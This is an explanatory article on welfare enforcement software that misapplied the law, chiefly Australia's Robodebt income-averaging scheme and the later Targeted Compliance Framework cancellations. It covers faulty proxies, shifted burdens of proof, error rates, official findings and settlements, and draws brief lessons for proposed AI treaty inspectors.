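# Enforcement software that misapplied the law, and the lessons for AI treaty inspectors

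## How a legal rule becomes a machine check

Governments use software to find people and organisations that break legal rules. A red-light camera photographs a car in an intersection, and a computer looks up the number plate and posts a fine. A benefits agency compares the earnings claimants reported with what their employers reported to the tax office, and demands money back where the figures differ. Such software costs little per case and checks far more cases than officials could by hand. But under Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. In both countries, the software or the procedure officials built around it did not follow the law.

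These failures are relevant to AI treaty inspectors, which are proposed AI systems that would examine confidential material held by a state or company and report whether its owner had broken an international agreement. No such inspector appears to be in operation, so ordinary enforcement software provides some of the closest evidence of how one might fail.

### Four stages, and a way to go wrong at each

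Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, the government pays a benefit every fortnight to people with little or no work, and reduces it according to what each person earned in that fortnight. In an invented example, the full benefit is $600, the first $100 of earnings does not reduce it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Someone who earns $500 in a fortnight is due $400, and someone who earns nothing is due the full $600. Anything the agency pays above the amount due is an overpayment.

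Before a computer can apply this rule to data, somebody has to write a machine-readable version of it, called an encoding. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides automated enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. Analysis combines two jobs that fail for different reasons, so it is clearer to count four stages: collecting data, inferring the fact the law depends on, testing that fact against a criterion, and imposing a consequence.

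Collecting data comes first, and agencies often save money here by reusing records gathered for another purpose. The benefit rule needs earnings by fortnight, but Australia's tax office held them by year. A royal commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt, reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that employers did not have to date a worker's earnings more precisely than the financial year. Suppose Anna earns $500 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, while Ben earns $250 in each. Under the invented rule, Anna is due $1,000 over the four weeks and Ben $1,050. An agency that has only the $500 total cannot tell the two cases apart, and care at later stages cannot recover the missing dates.

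Reusing data can itself break the law. The commission saw a serious question about whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the data for this use, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a page by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia.

At the inference stage, the system must use the data it holds to establish the fact on which the law depends. If the data do not contain that fact, designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system checks instead. Robodebt used average income as a proxy for what a person actually earned in a given fortnight. Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, compares this to working out a fortnight's rainfall by dividing the year's total by 26. The proxy works tolerably well for salaried workers but badly for students because, as an article on Austaxpolicy points out, the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

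An agency can reasonably use a proxy to choose which cases to investigate, but it goes wrong when it decides cases on the proxy alone. Before Robodebt, Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, already compared its files with tax data. When the two didn't match, an officer would open the file and look for the real figures.

Next the system tests the inferred fact against a violation criterion, the condition that makes it report a breach. For the invented rule, the criterion is that the agency paid more for a fortnight than the person was due. Real statutes contain definitions, exclusions and amounts that change from year to year, and a programmer can misread any of them or fail to keep up with changes. Suppose the legislature raises the free amount from $100 to $150 and nobody updates the program. A person who earned $300 in a fortnight, and whom the agency paid correctly,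 now appears to owe $25. Misreadings happen in practice too, and the royal commission's overview lists particular allowances and payments that the Robodebt system treated wrongly.

Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers inevitably alter rules when they write them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers of American benefit systems put in erroneous rules more often by mistake or inattention than by design. Citron's claim of inevitability is strong, and researchers have since tested something close to it by giving several people the same law to encode. The point about review looks harder to dispute, and the problem may get worse. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues describe a state agency in the United States that claimed its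 AI system "taught itself" all the eligibility rules. If that claim is accurate, an outsider may have no written encoding to compare with the statute.

The last step is to attach a consequence. Recovering an overpayment requires only that the overpayment happened, but a penalty usually requires fault as well. Software that detects only the overpayment can easily impose the penalty too. Australian law added a ten per cent "recovery fee" to some debts. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, explains that the fee applied only if the person had refused or failed to provide information and had no reasonable excuse. Under the older procedure, an officer had to be satisfied of this before charging the fee. The automated system charged it whenever the recipient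 did not reply, or replied that no personal factors had affected their ability to declare income correctly. Some of the people who did not reply had moved house and never seen the letter. Until August 2016, the letters did not mention that a reasonable excuse made a difference to the fee.

The fee also shows how an error at one stage carries into later ones. According to the commission's overview, internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. A guess made at the inference stage was thus treated, two stages later, as evidence of misconduct. Gilman writes that in the United States, welfare fraud generally means intentional misrepresentation, and that before the pandemic most of what officials called fraud came from honest mistakes or from theft by others, such as caseworkers. A system that doesn't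 check for intent will count honest mistakes as fraud.

### Faulty encodings and harsh rules

All of these are departures from the rule, but some enforcement software does harm by correctly applying a harsh rule. If a statute cancelled a whole year's benefit for anyone who misreported a single fortnight, a program that applied it perfectly would take thousands of dollars from a person who forgot to report one $20 shift.

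To tell a faulty encoding from a faithful encoding of a harsh rule, a judge can apply the rule by hand to the true facts. If the judge's result differs from the machine's, something is wrong with the data, the proxy, the criterion or the penalty, and the agency can correct it and repay people without any change in the law. If the results agree, better software will not help and may make things worse by catching more people. Only the legislature, or an official with the power to make exceptions, can then provide relief.

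Robodebt clearly fails this test. The Australian rule was fairly generous. It followed actual fortnightly earnings so that someone who earned little or nothing in a fortnight would get help then. The Dutch scandal involved both kinds of problem, which is one reason people still argue about how much of it to blame on the software.

Automation can also expose harshness in a law that nobody had noticed. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislatures write many laws assuming, without saying so, that enforcement will be lenient, because officials have limited time and some discretion over which cases to pursue. When automation removes those limits, the same text can treat people more harshly. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so they are slightly more lenient than the rule. Hartzog and colleagues want designers who automate one part of enforcement to keep, or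 add, human inefficiency in another.

One objection is that discretion also harms people, because officials can use it unevenly and real breaches go unpunished. Much of the disagreement is about whether the legislature would have passed the rule if it had expected full enforcement, and that is seldom clear from the statute's text.

### Who has to prove what

The party that bears the burden of proof must prove the disputed fact or lose. In a dispute over an old overpayment, the outcome depends on who bears that burden whenever the payslips are gone.

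In Australia, the burden of proof lay with the agency. Carney argues from the Social Security Act, under which a debt exists only where a provision creates it, and no provision creates one from a mismatch between two databases. Centrelink therefore had to show that it had paid a particular person more than that person was due. In *McDonald*, a 1984 case, the Full Federal Court placed what an article on Austaxpolicy calls the "practical onus" on the agency. On Carney's reading, an agency that cannot produce enough evidence has no debt to collect. A High Court principle from 1938 also requires better evidence for a serious allegation than for a trivial one.

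Parliament never repealed any of this, but Centrelink's procedure shifted the burden to recipients. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the royal commission, describes the sequence. The system inferred from averaged tax data that a recipient had under-reported income for a fortnight. Centrelink then invited the recipient to rebut the inference, and demanded repayment if the recipient failed to do so.

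There is a decent case for asking recipients to explain a discrepancy, since they know their own work history, and Glenn thought it entirely reasonable for an agency guarding public money to ask. But it matters what the agency does when it gets no answer, or a poor one. Under the older procedure, an officer then used legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer, so a recipient's silence created more work for the agency, whereas under the automated procedure it led to a debt.

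Recipients were also badly placed to carry the burden. They could not compel employers to hand over records, and some employers had closed. Centrelink's questions went back five years or more, yet its website, at least at the start of the scheme, said people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Carney concludes in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* that legal responsibility for establishing the debt had always stayed with Centrelink where a person could not easily provide records. Many people who received a letter had no way of knowing that, and some paid.

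### Two ways to count errors

Two easily confused numbers measure how often a system accuses people wrongly. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant people whom the system reports. The wrong-report share is the share of reported breaches that are not breaches.

When few people break a rule, a check with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong in a large share of its reports. Suppose a check rarely flags an honest claimant and catches nearly every dishonest one. If almost all claimants are honest, the small fraction of them it flags can outnumber the dishonest claimants it catches, and most of the accused are then innocent. An agency that advertises the false-alarm rate may be telling the truth, but an accused person needs to know the share of its reports that are wrong.

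The wrong-report share also depends on whom the agency checks. Centrelink used to find roughly 300,000 mismatches a year, rank them by risk and investigate about 20,000 of the riskiest. Under Robodebt it set out to pursue all of them. The wrong-report share would likely rise as the same test reached less suspicious files, and the commission judged in its overview that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. Carney's figure that only seven per cent of mismatches led to debts under the old procedure cannot show how many mismatches were real overpayments. It probably reflects how many files officers had time for, since 20,000 out of 300,000 is just under seven per cent.

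Glenn reported a different figure. About 20 per cent of the people whom Centrelink asked to explain a discrepancy turned out to owe nothing, much the same as under the manual procedure, and he objected to critics who called this an error rate. He was right that it is not a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the compliant people who never got a letter. It is closer to a wrong-report share, if each letter counts as a report, but it is too low because anyone who owed nothing and did not manage to explain was recorded as a debtor. In a 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of recipients made contact after the first letter. A debt that fell from $2,203 to $332 once an officer looked at the payslips still counted as a debt. Glenn's general assurance that the debts were accurate, given the information Centrelink had, also deserves little weight because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that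 an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Glenn asked Centrelink's parent department whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it had not.

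## Robodebt: annual income spread evenly over fortnights

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing that total evenly across the fortnights.

The royal commission's overview, reproduced in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the steps. Where the tax office's figure for a recipient differed from the earnings declared to Centrelink, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, told the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient did not reply, sent details that did not explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's figure was correct, the system divided that figure equally among the fortnights of a review period, often the period of employment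 the employer had stated. If the average for a fortnight was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system counted that fortnight as overpaid. The department then demanded the money, and could deduct it from current benefits, seize a tax refund or send debt collectors.

### A false debt, step by step

Suppose Carla receives a benefit from July to December while she studies. She earns nothing in those 13 fortnights and correctly reports this to Centrelink. In January she gives up the benefit and starts a job that pays $2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights left in the financial year. She owes the government nothing, whatever the thresholds of the income test, because she had no income in any fortnight for which it paid her.

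Her employer reports $26,000 for the financial year and gives no narrower dates. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to $1,000 each, including the 13 in which she was studying. The real rates and thresholds depended on the benefit and the year, so the invented rule used earlier will serve for the arithmetic: a full benefit of $600, a free amount of $100, and a reduction of 50 cents for each further dollar. On an income of $1,000, Carla would be due

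$600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $150.

Centrelink paid her $600 each fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The ten per cent fee raises the demand to $6,435. Even without the fee, the department is demanding back three quarters of the $7,800 she received.

Suppose someone earns E dollars in a year, all of it outside the n fortnights on benefit. Under the invented rule, the false debt is n × 0.5 × (E/26 − 100). The debt arises once E passes $2,600, which Carla would earn in less than three weeks. Once E passes $33,800, the averaged income reduces the benefit to zero, so the department reclaims everything it paid.

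The error in Carla's case comes from the dates her employer reported. If the employer had reported that she worked from January to June, the system would have put $2,000 into fortnights when she received no benefit and found no debt.

Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case that ended the practice, had a year like Carla's in reverse. She worked full time for the first six months of the financial year, then stopped to study on Austudy, a student benefit. Centrelink spread her wages over all 26 fortnights and claimed $2,754, according to Carney (2019). Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address, so she found out only when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She told the royal commission that the mistake was obvious.

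Accurate dates would not have protected people whose pay varied while they were on benefit. Anna, from the earlier example, earned $500 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, and Centrelink correctly paid her $400 and then $600. Averaging puts her income at $250 a fortnight, which would entitle her to $525 each time. A system that examines each fortnight separately will calculate that Centrelink overpaid her by $75 in the second. If it does not offset this against the $125 underpayment it would calculate for the first, it will send Anna a debt, although the averaged figures imply that she was underpaid by $50 over the four weeks.

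Few recipients had earnings steady enough for averaging to work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, tested this in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which he summarised on Austaxpolicy. He used government records from 2010–11 to 2018–19 for the payments that accounted for about 91 per cent of the people under review. Among recipients with any income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with about 5 per cent on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and on Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent on parenting payments. More than 90 per cent of the people with variable income had periods when they earned over $100 a fortnight more or less than their average, and for more than 80 per cent the gap exceeded $200.

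Many people also moved on and off benefits, as Carla did. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during that year about 500,000 joined them and 325,000 left.

Whiteford's percentages are not a false-alarm rate, because they describe everyone who had income while on these payments, whereas Robodebt reviewed people whose two records disagreed, and because a $100 variation might change a debt by very little. But selecting people this way probably made false alarms more common. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed a benefit for the other half will tend to show a mismatch, because the tax total includes wages that the person had no reason to declare to Centrelink.

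Whiteford also pointed out that since 1980 Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging was most likely to produce false debts for recipients who had taken such work.

### Three separate faults

Robodebt relied on an unsound inference, put the burden of proof on the wrong party, and imposed penalties without evidence of misconduct. These faults can occur separately, and each needs a different remedy.

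In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that to make the inference sound, the department would have needed evidence that the recipient had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared to the tax office. By that standard, averaging is sound for a clerk on a fixed salary who worked all year, but for few of the people in Whiteford's data.

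The department also disregarded evidence it already held about what recipients earned in each fortnight. Recipients had declared their earnings to Centrelink as they went along. People make mistakes in these declarations, and some have a motive to understate their earnings, but the declarations at least cover the right fortnight. In a submission in one of the Robodebt cases, Victoria Legal Aid argued that the decision-maker had not really evaluated the client's own reports, and had not asked the employer for information that the Commonwealth could have obtained.

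The system also had ordinary software defects. It sometimes deleted income that people had previously declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or the employer had already provided. According to the royal commission report, as excerpted by Self Employed Australia, the department publicly dismissed these claims as incorrect, although it had recognised the need for a manual check. Better programming could have fixed these defects, but it would not have changed the averaging.

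The agency had the legal burden of proving a debt, but in practice that burden fell on the recipient. The royal commission describes how the department shifted it. Its letters told people "You need to tell us", as though they had a legal duty to reply, but the department did not issue the letters under any of its statutory powers to require information. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt.

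Cooperating could be as harmful as staying silent. If Carla had logged on, she would have seen her employer's name and the sum of $26,000, and the letter would have told her to confirm them if they were right, which they were. Some recipients in her position confirmed the figure, and the department then averaged it and raised a debt against them. Nobody had warned them that the department would use a truthful answer about the year as evidence of their income in individual fortnights.

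An agency can reasonably ask for an explanation when it already has evidence of an overpayment, such as a payslip showing that Carla had worked in September. Robodebt asked people to rebut an average of their annual income, which did not show when they had earned the money.

The department also presumed misconduct when it charged the ten per cent fee. Carla reported her income correctly every fortnight, so the $585 fee would punish her for something she had not done. The royal commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for the fee when designing the scheme. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Services, the peak body for community services, objected to the minister that the department was charging the fee without having established that it had contacted the recipient.

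### Why averaging had caused less trouble before

Before 2015, Centrelink officers averaged incomes in limited circumstances, often because the recipient agreed that the result reflected their actual earnings. Such agreement provided something close to the evidence that the Solicitor-General later found missing. Officials still cited this earlier averaging to argue that nothing had changed.

An officer also looked for the real figures before raising a debt, so an average was at most one item in the file they reviewed.

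On the Solicitor-General's reasoning, an officer who averaged income without agreement or other evidence made the same legal mistake that was built into Robodebt. The older practice kept such mistakes few and gave somebody a chance to notice them. Robodebt removed both limits. The department planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years, about fourteen times the previous annual rate of roughly 20,000, and expected most of them to take place entirely online. The forecast savings depended on keeping officers out of the process, so the department could not easily have restored the human check without revising the budget figures.

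### How many people, and how many wrong debts

The most recent totals come from the Federal Court's June 2026 judgment approving a settlement with the victims, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of just under $2,000 each. The royal commission's totals, three years earlier, were slightly lower, at $1.751 billion and $746 million.

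These totals count unlawful debts, not all of which were false. The government had no proper legal basis for any demand that rested on averaging alone, even when the recipient had been overpaid, as some had. The royal commission acknowledged that people with irregular earnings could find it hard to avoid errors when declaring income, because their pay periods did not always match Centrelink's fortnights.

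The share of Robodebt's reported debts that were wrong is unknown. In 2020 the government took the fairest course and decided to refund or cancel every debt based even partly on averaging, so it did not have to work out what each person really owed.

There is better evidence on how many debts lacked proof. The royal commission inferred from the poor response to the 2015 pilot that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. According to the department's own figures for the first months of the online system, by 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the process.

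### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came in late 2014, before the scheme existed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the Act, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services told ministers in a briefing that the proposal would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and consider what changes in the law it needed.

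By 3 March the draft for Cabinet no longer mentioned the need for legislation. It did not mention averaging either, and it contained an assurance that the method of assessing income and calculating overpayments would stay the same. The royal commission called that assurance false. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the measure on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The government expected the whole package to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. To legalise averaging, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier.

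Morrison argued that he respected the experience of public servants, set the policy direction and expected them to deliver it. The royal commission did not accept this. He had read a few weeks earlier that the plan needed legislation, he knew that it still involved averaging, and he did not ask why the advice had apparently reversed. In the commission's view, he had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

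The department moved from a limited release of about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, without properly evaluating the pilot. By December newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. There were reports of suicide. In February 2017 a department employee named Taylor emailed the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, to warn of a "very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, which describes the email, adds that the tax office asked in July for an assurance about how the department was using its data.

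Ministers publicly maintained that the system had not changed and that the government was rightly recovering taxpayers' money. The first claim was partly true because the data-matching was old, but a mismatch could now become a debt without anyone confirming it. The department paused the online system in January 2017, but only to fix problems with recipients' experience of it, and then resumed it.

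#### The Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, opened in early 2017, was probably the best early chance to stop the scheme. The Department of Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer, who thought the government could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given the chance to provide information and had not done so. The lawyer cited no statute or case for this. According to the royal commission's findings, as reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the advice was wrong and the lawyer had been under pressure.

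Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2017 advice but withheld the contrary advice from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over and told him that the Department of Human Services had since changed its plans so that recipients could correct the tax data, and that this had removed the legal objection. The royal commission found this explanation untrue, because the plans had always given recipients that opportunity. Even if it had been true, it would not have answered the objection, because a chance to correct a figure does not turn a yearly total into evidence of income in a particular fortnight.

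When a recipient failed to reply, the department could still require payroll records from the employer, as officers had done before 2015. Averaging was therefore not the "last resort" that the department claimed as its main defence for years. Officials repeated the claim to the Ombudsman in 2018, saying that averaged data were the best available evidence and that they used them only when the customer had not taken the opportunity to provide something better. But averaging produced three quarters of the outcomes, which is too many for a last resort. Any agency that receives no reply has the same difficulty getting evidence. Legally, if the department could find no evidence at all, the government had not proved a debt.

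In April 2017 the Ombudsman decided not to raise the question of legal authority in his report and concluded that the business rules accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. Ministers and officials then cited this conclusion to journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Department of Human Services dissuaded the Ombudsman from mentioning legality in a 2019 follow-up report.

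#### The tribunal

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Appealing took some confidence and an understanding of the debt, which the department's documents made almost impossible to gain. Some people managed it, and tribunal members set their debts aside because an average, by itself, could not prove what someone had earned. One of these members, the legal scholar Terry Carney, already cited here, gave the first of his five such decisions on 8 March 2017, according to Bill Shorten, who later became the minister responsible for the subject and was a political opponent of those who created the scheme. In the same interview, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten said the tribunal had ruled on averaging in at least 424 cases.

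The tribunal's decisions did not stop the scheme. When a member set a debt aside, the department complied in that case, for instance by collecting other evidence and recalculating, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. By law the government had to pay due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying its policy. If the Department of Human Services thought the decisions were wrong, its arrangements with the Department of Social Services required it to refer them so that officials could consider an appeal to the tribunal's second tier.

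The department did not appeal. Carney told the royal commission that in his long experience it "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). Here it had reason not to, because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions and an appeal would have made the reasoning public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. By not appealing, the department lost only a single debt and avoided the risk of losing the method. Some of those responsible may not have known what the tribunal was deciding. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that robodebts could not be legally enforced.

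In mid-2018 one tribunal decision finally reached the Department of Social Services, partly because the member had relied on an article by Carney. The department asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm sent a draft concluding that the government could not lawfully determine entitlement by averaging what employers had reported to the tax office. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

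#### The courts

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone without a consistent fortnightly income, and that no statute allowed the department to assume otherwise. The department could defend averaging in court and get a ruling, or recalculate the debt from other evidence, arrive at zero and hope the case would end. It recalculated, which was how it had dealt with the tribunal. This time its lawyers also persuaded it to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion, and in September he gave the one set out above.

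Amato's case was next, and the government conceded it before trial. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of tax office data. Lawyers for recipients filed a class action the same day. On 27 November Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The orders recorded that the decision-maker had "no probative material" for assuming that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight (The Canberra Times, *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*). The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense" (Information Age, *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, 2019). The penalty fee and the seizure of her tax refund were also unlawful (Victoria Legal Aid, *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’*, 2019).

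Because the parties agreed to the orders, the judge did not have to rule on the competing arguments about averaging. *Masterton* had also ended without a ruling on the method, and the class action would later settle. The government gave up averaging without ever defending it in open court, which is some evidence that its own lawyers thought the defence was weak.

### Inquiries and settlements

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to fail if it fought the class action's claim for unjust enrichment, which was that it had kept money it had no right to. On 29 May the government announced that it would refund what people had repaid, and it later reduced the outstanding averaged debts to zero. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to begin. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called Robodebt a "shameful chapter"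 in public administration. The $1.2 billion in the title of The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) presumably includes the refunds and cancelled debts. The new money was $112 million, paid in place of interest and including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

After a change of government in 2022, ministers set up the royal commission under Catherine Holmes. Her report of July 2023 described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Several of its 57 recommendations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023) respond to the failures described above. They include publishing first-tier tribunal decisions that raise significant points of law, legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman, and opening the rules and algorithms behind automated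 decisions to independent experts. The government, which counted 56 recommendations, accepted all of them at least in principle.

Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. After taking evidence from more than 40 witnesses, the anti-corruption commission found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

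The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it judged the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made to investigators. The Commission used a lower standard, the balance of probabilities, for its own findings, but it also applied a 1938 High Court principle that serious allegations need strong evidence. The Department of Human Services had not required strong evidence before accusing recipients.

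The royal commission's work also reopened the class action. It had published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen when they settled in 2021. Some of these suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. Two group members sought to appeal against the settlement to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, the likely harm. After a mediation in July 2025, the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. The new sum comprises $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs.

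Beach approved this settlement on 23 June 2026, calling the scheme a fiasco and an abrogation of ministerial responsibility. He thought the victims would easily have shown that the Commonwealth was liable for what its officials did, and that the misfeasance case was strongest for the years after 2017, when the problems were plain. He made these remarks to explain why the settlement was reasonable, not as findings after a trial, and he noted that misfeasance is hard to prove.

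Under the settlement, people can take a fixed $1,750 without further proof if their whole debt came from averaging and they paid some of it, or if they paid more than they owed once the department had recalculated. People who paid nothing, or no more than the recalculated debt, can take $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which could bring considerably more. People who answered the letters with their own income details, and whose debt was calculated from those details, get nothing. The settlement also covers some close relatives of people whose deaths a robodebt materially contributed to.

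About 116,000 people had registered and 467 had lodged objections by March 2026. One objector complained that victims again had to supply proof, this time of harm, from a period when many could not afford a doctor or keep records. Beach considered the requirement proportionate for those who had paid nothing, because their loss was not self-evident. According to the projections given to Beach, the administrator will finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

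## Australian welfare software after Robodebt: law and code out of step

Before Robodebt began, government lawyers had doubted that it was lawful. In two other Australian cases, officials seem to have believed for years that they were following the law. In one, Parliament changed the law but the agencies did not update their software. In the other, officials misread the law and made the same miscalculation for about three decades.

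### A "must" that became a "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises people on unemployment and related benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, pays and cancels the benefits. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit point. After five demerits, and an interview to check that they were able to do the tasks, the person enters a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. After a third, Services Australia cancels the benefit, so the person loses four weeks' payment and has to apply again.

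The law originally set a two-part test for this cancellation. The official *must* cancel if the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and did not satisfy the official that they had a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may" and also required the official to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the failure. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

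The software kept applying the old test. When an officer found no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the benefit at once. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officers did not consider the new question either. The agencies cancelled 964 people's payments this way before the department's secretary, its most senior official, stopped the practice on 4 July 2024, nearly 27 months after the law changed.

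The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful, but some of the 964 people might still have lost their benefit if an officer had considered the question. Running a corrected program over the old cases would not show which ones, because the amendment did not list what an official should take into account.

On this point, the software stopped matching the law on 8 April 2022, although nobody had altered the code.

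The change mattered most to jobseekers who could not prove an excuse. In a debt case the agency bears the burden of proof, but here the Act requires jobseekers to satisfy the official that they had an excuse. The new discretion gave those who failed to do so another chance to keep their benefit, but the software removed that chance.

### Why nobody updated the system

Services Australia noticed the change in wording while the bill was still a draft. In April 2021 it asked the employment department for more detail and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting on 27 April, the department wrote that the bill was meant to give existing processes better legal support and that it expected no changes to them. Services Australia raised no further concerns.

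The department's policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. The lawyers later said the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions. Either group could probably have found the problem by telling the other what it knew.

Before each software release, staff checked that the code matched the department's business rules. The amendment led to no new release or business rules, so it gave nobody a reason to run these tests, and the software would presumably have passed them anyway. Services Australia's quality checkers were unlikely to catch the error because they also assumed that the automatic step was lawful. The Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to base their tests on the legislation and to keep monitoring a system throughout its life.

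Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024, but let the cancellations continue until July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped them in September, when the risk was still uncertain. He thought it knew enough to stop them after the March draft, and that by waiting it had passed the risk to jobseekers. When the cancellations stopped in July, the department did not announce this publicly, and it did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November.

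The pause also left out another section of the Act, under which 45 more people automatically lost their benefits before the department paused that section too on 24 September.

Parliament had foreseen some of these problems, and the 2022 Act required the department's secretary to issue a "digital protections framework" covering matters such as natural justice and transparency. Officials drafted one but deferred it after the Robodebt royal commission so that it would be consistent with planned government-wide rules on automated decisions. The framework was still not in place when the Ombudsman reported in August 2025.

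In April 2020 the department's IT staff found a fault in this software that kept people in the penalty zone too long, and they later found another with the same effect. Together these faults affected 1,165 people. The department fixed both in August and September 2023, but the fixes created a new fault that imposed 99 incorrect penalties on 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the system in June 2025. It could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and it found that the system's logic did not match the legislation.

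### Pay that straddled two fortnights

The second case, income apportionment, is much older and affected far more people. Until 7 December 2020, the law counted income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Many payslips did not show which days someone had worked, and employers' pay periods often straddled two Centrelink fortnights. When Centrelink could not tell how to divide the pay, it spread the total evenly over the days the payslip covered. The law allowed Centrelink to spread pay across fortnights this way only for people with regular hours and pay.

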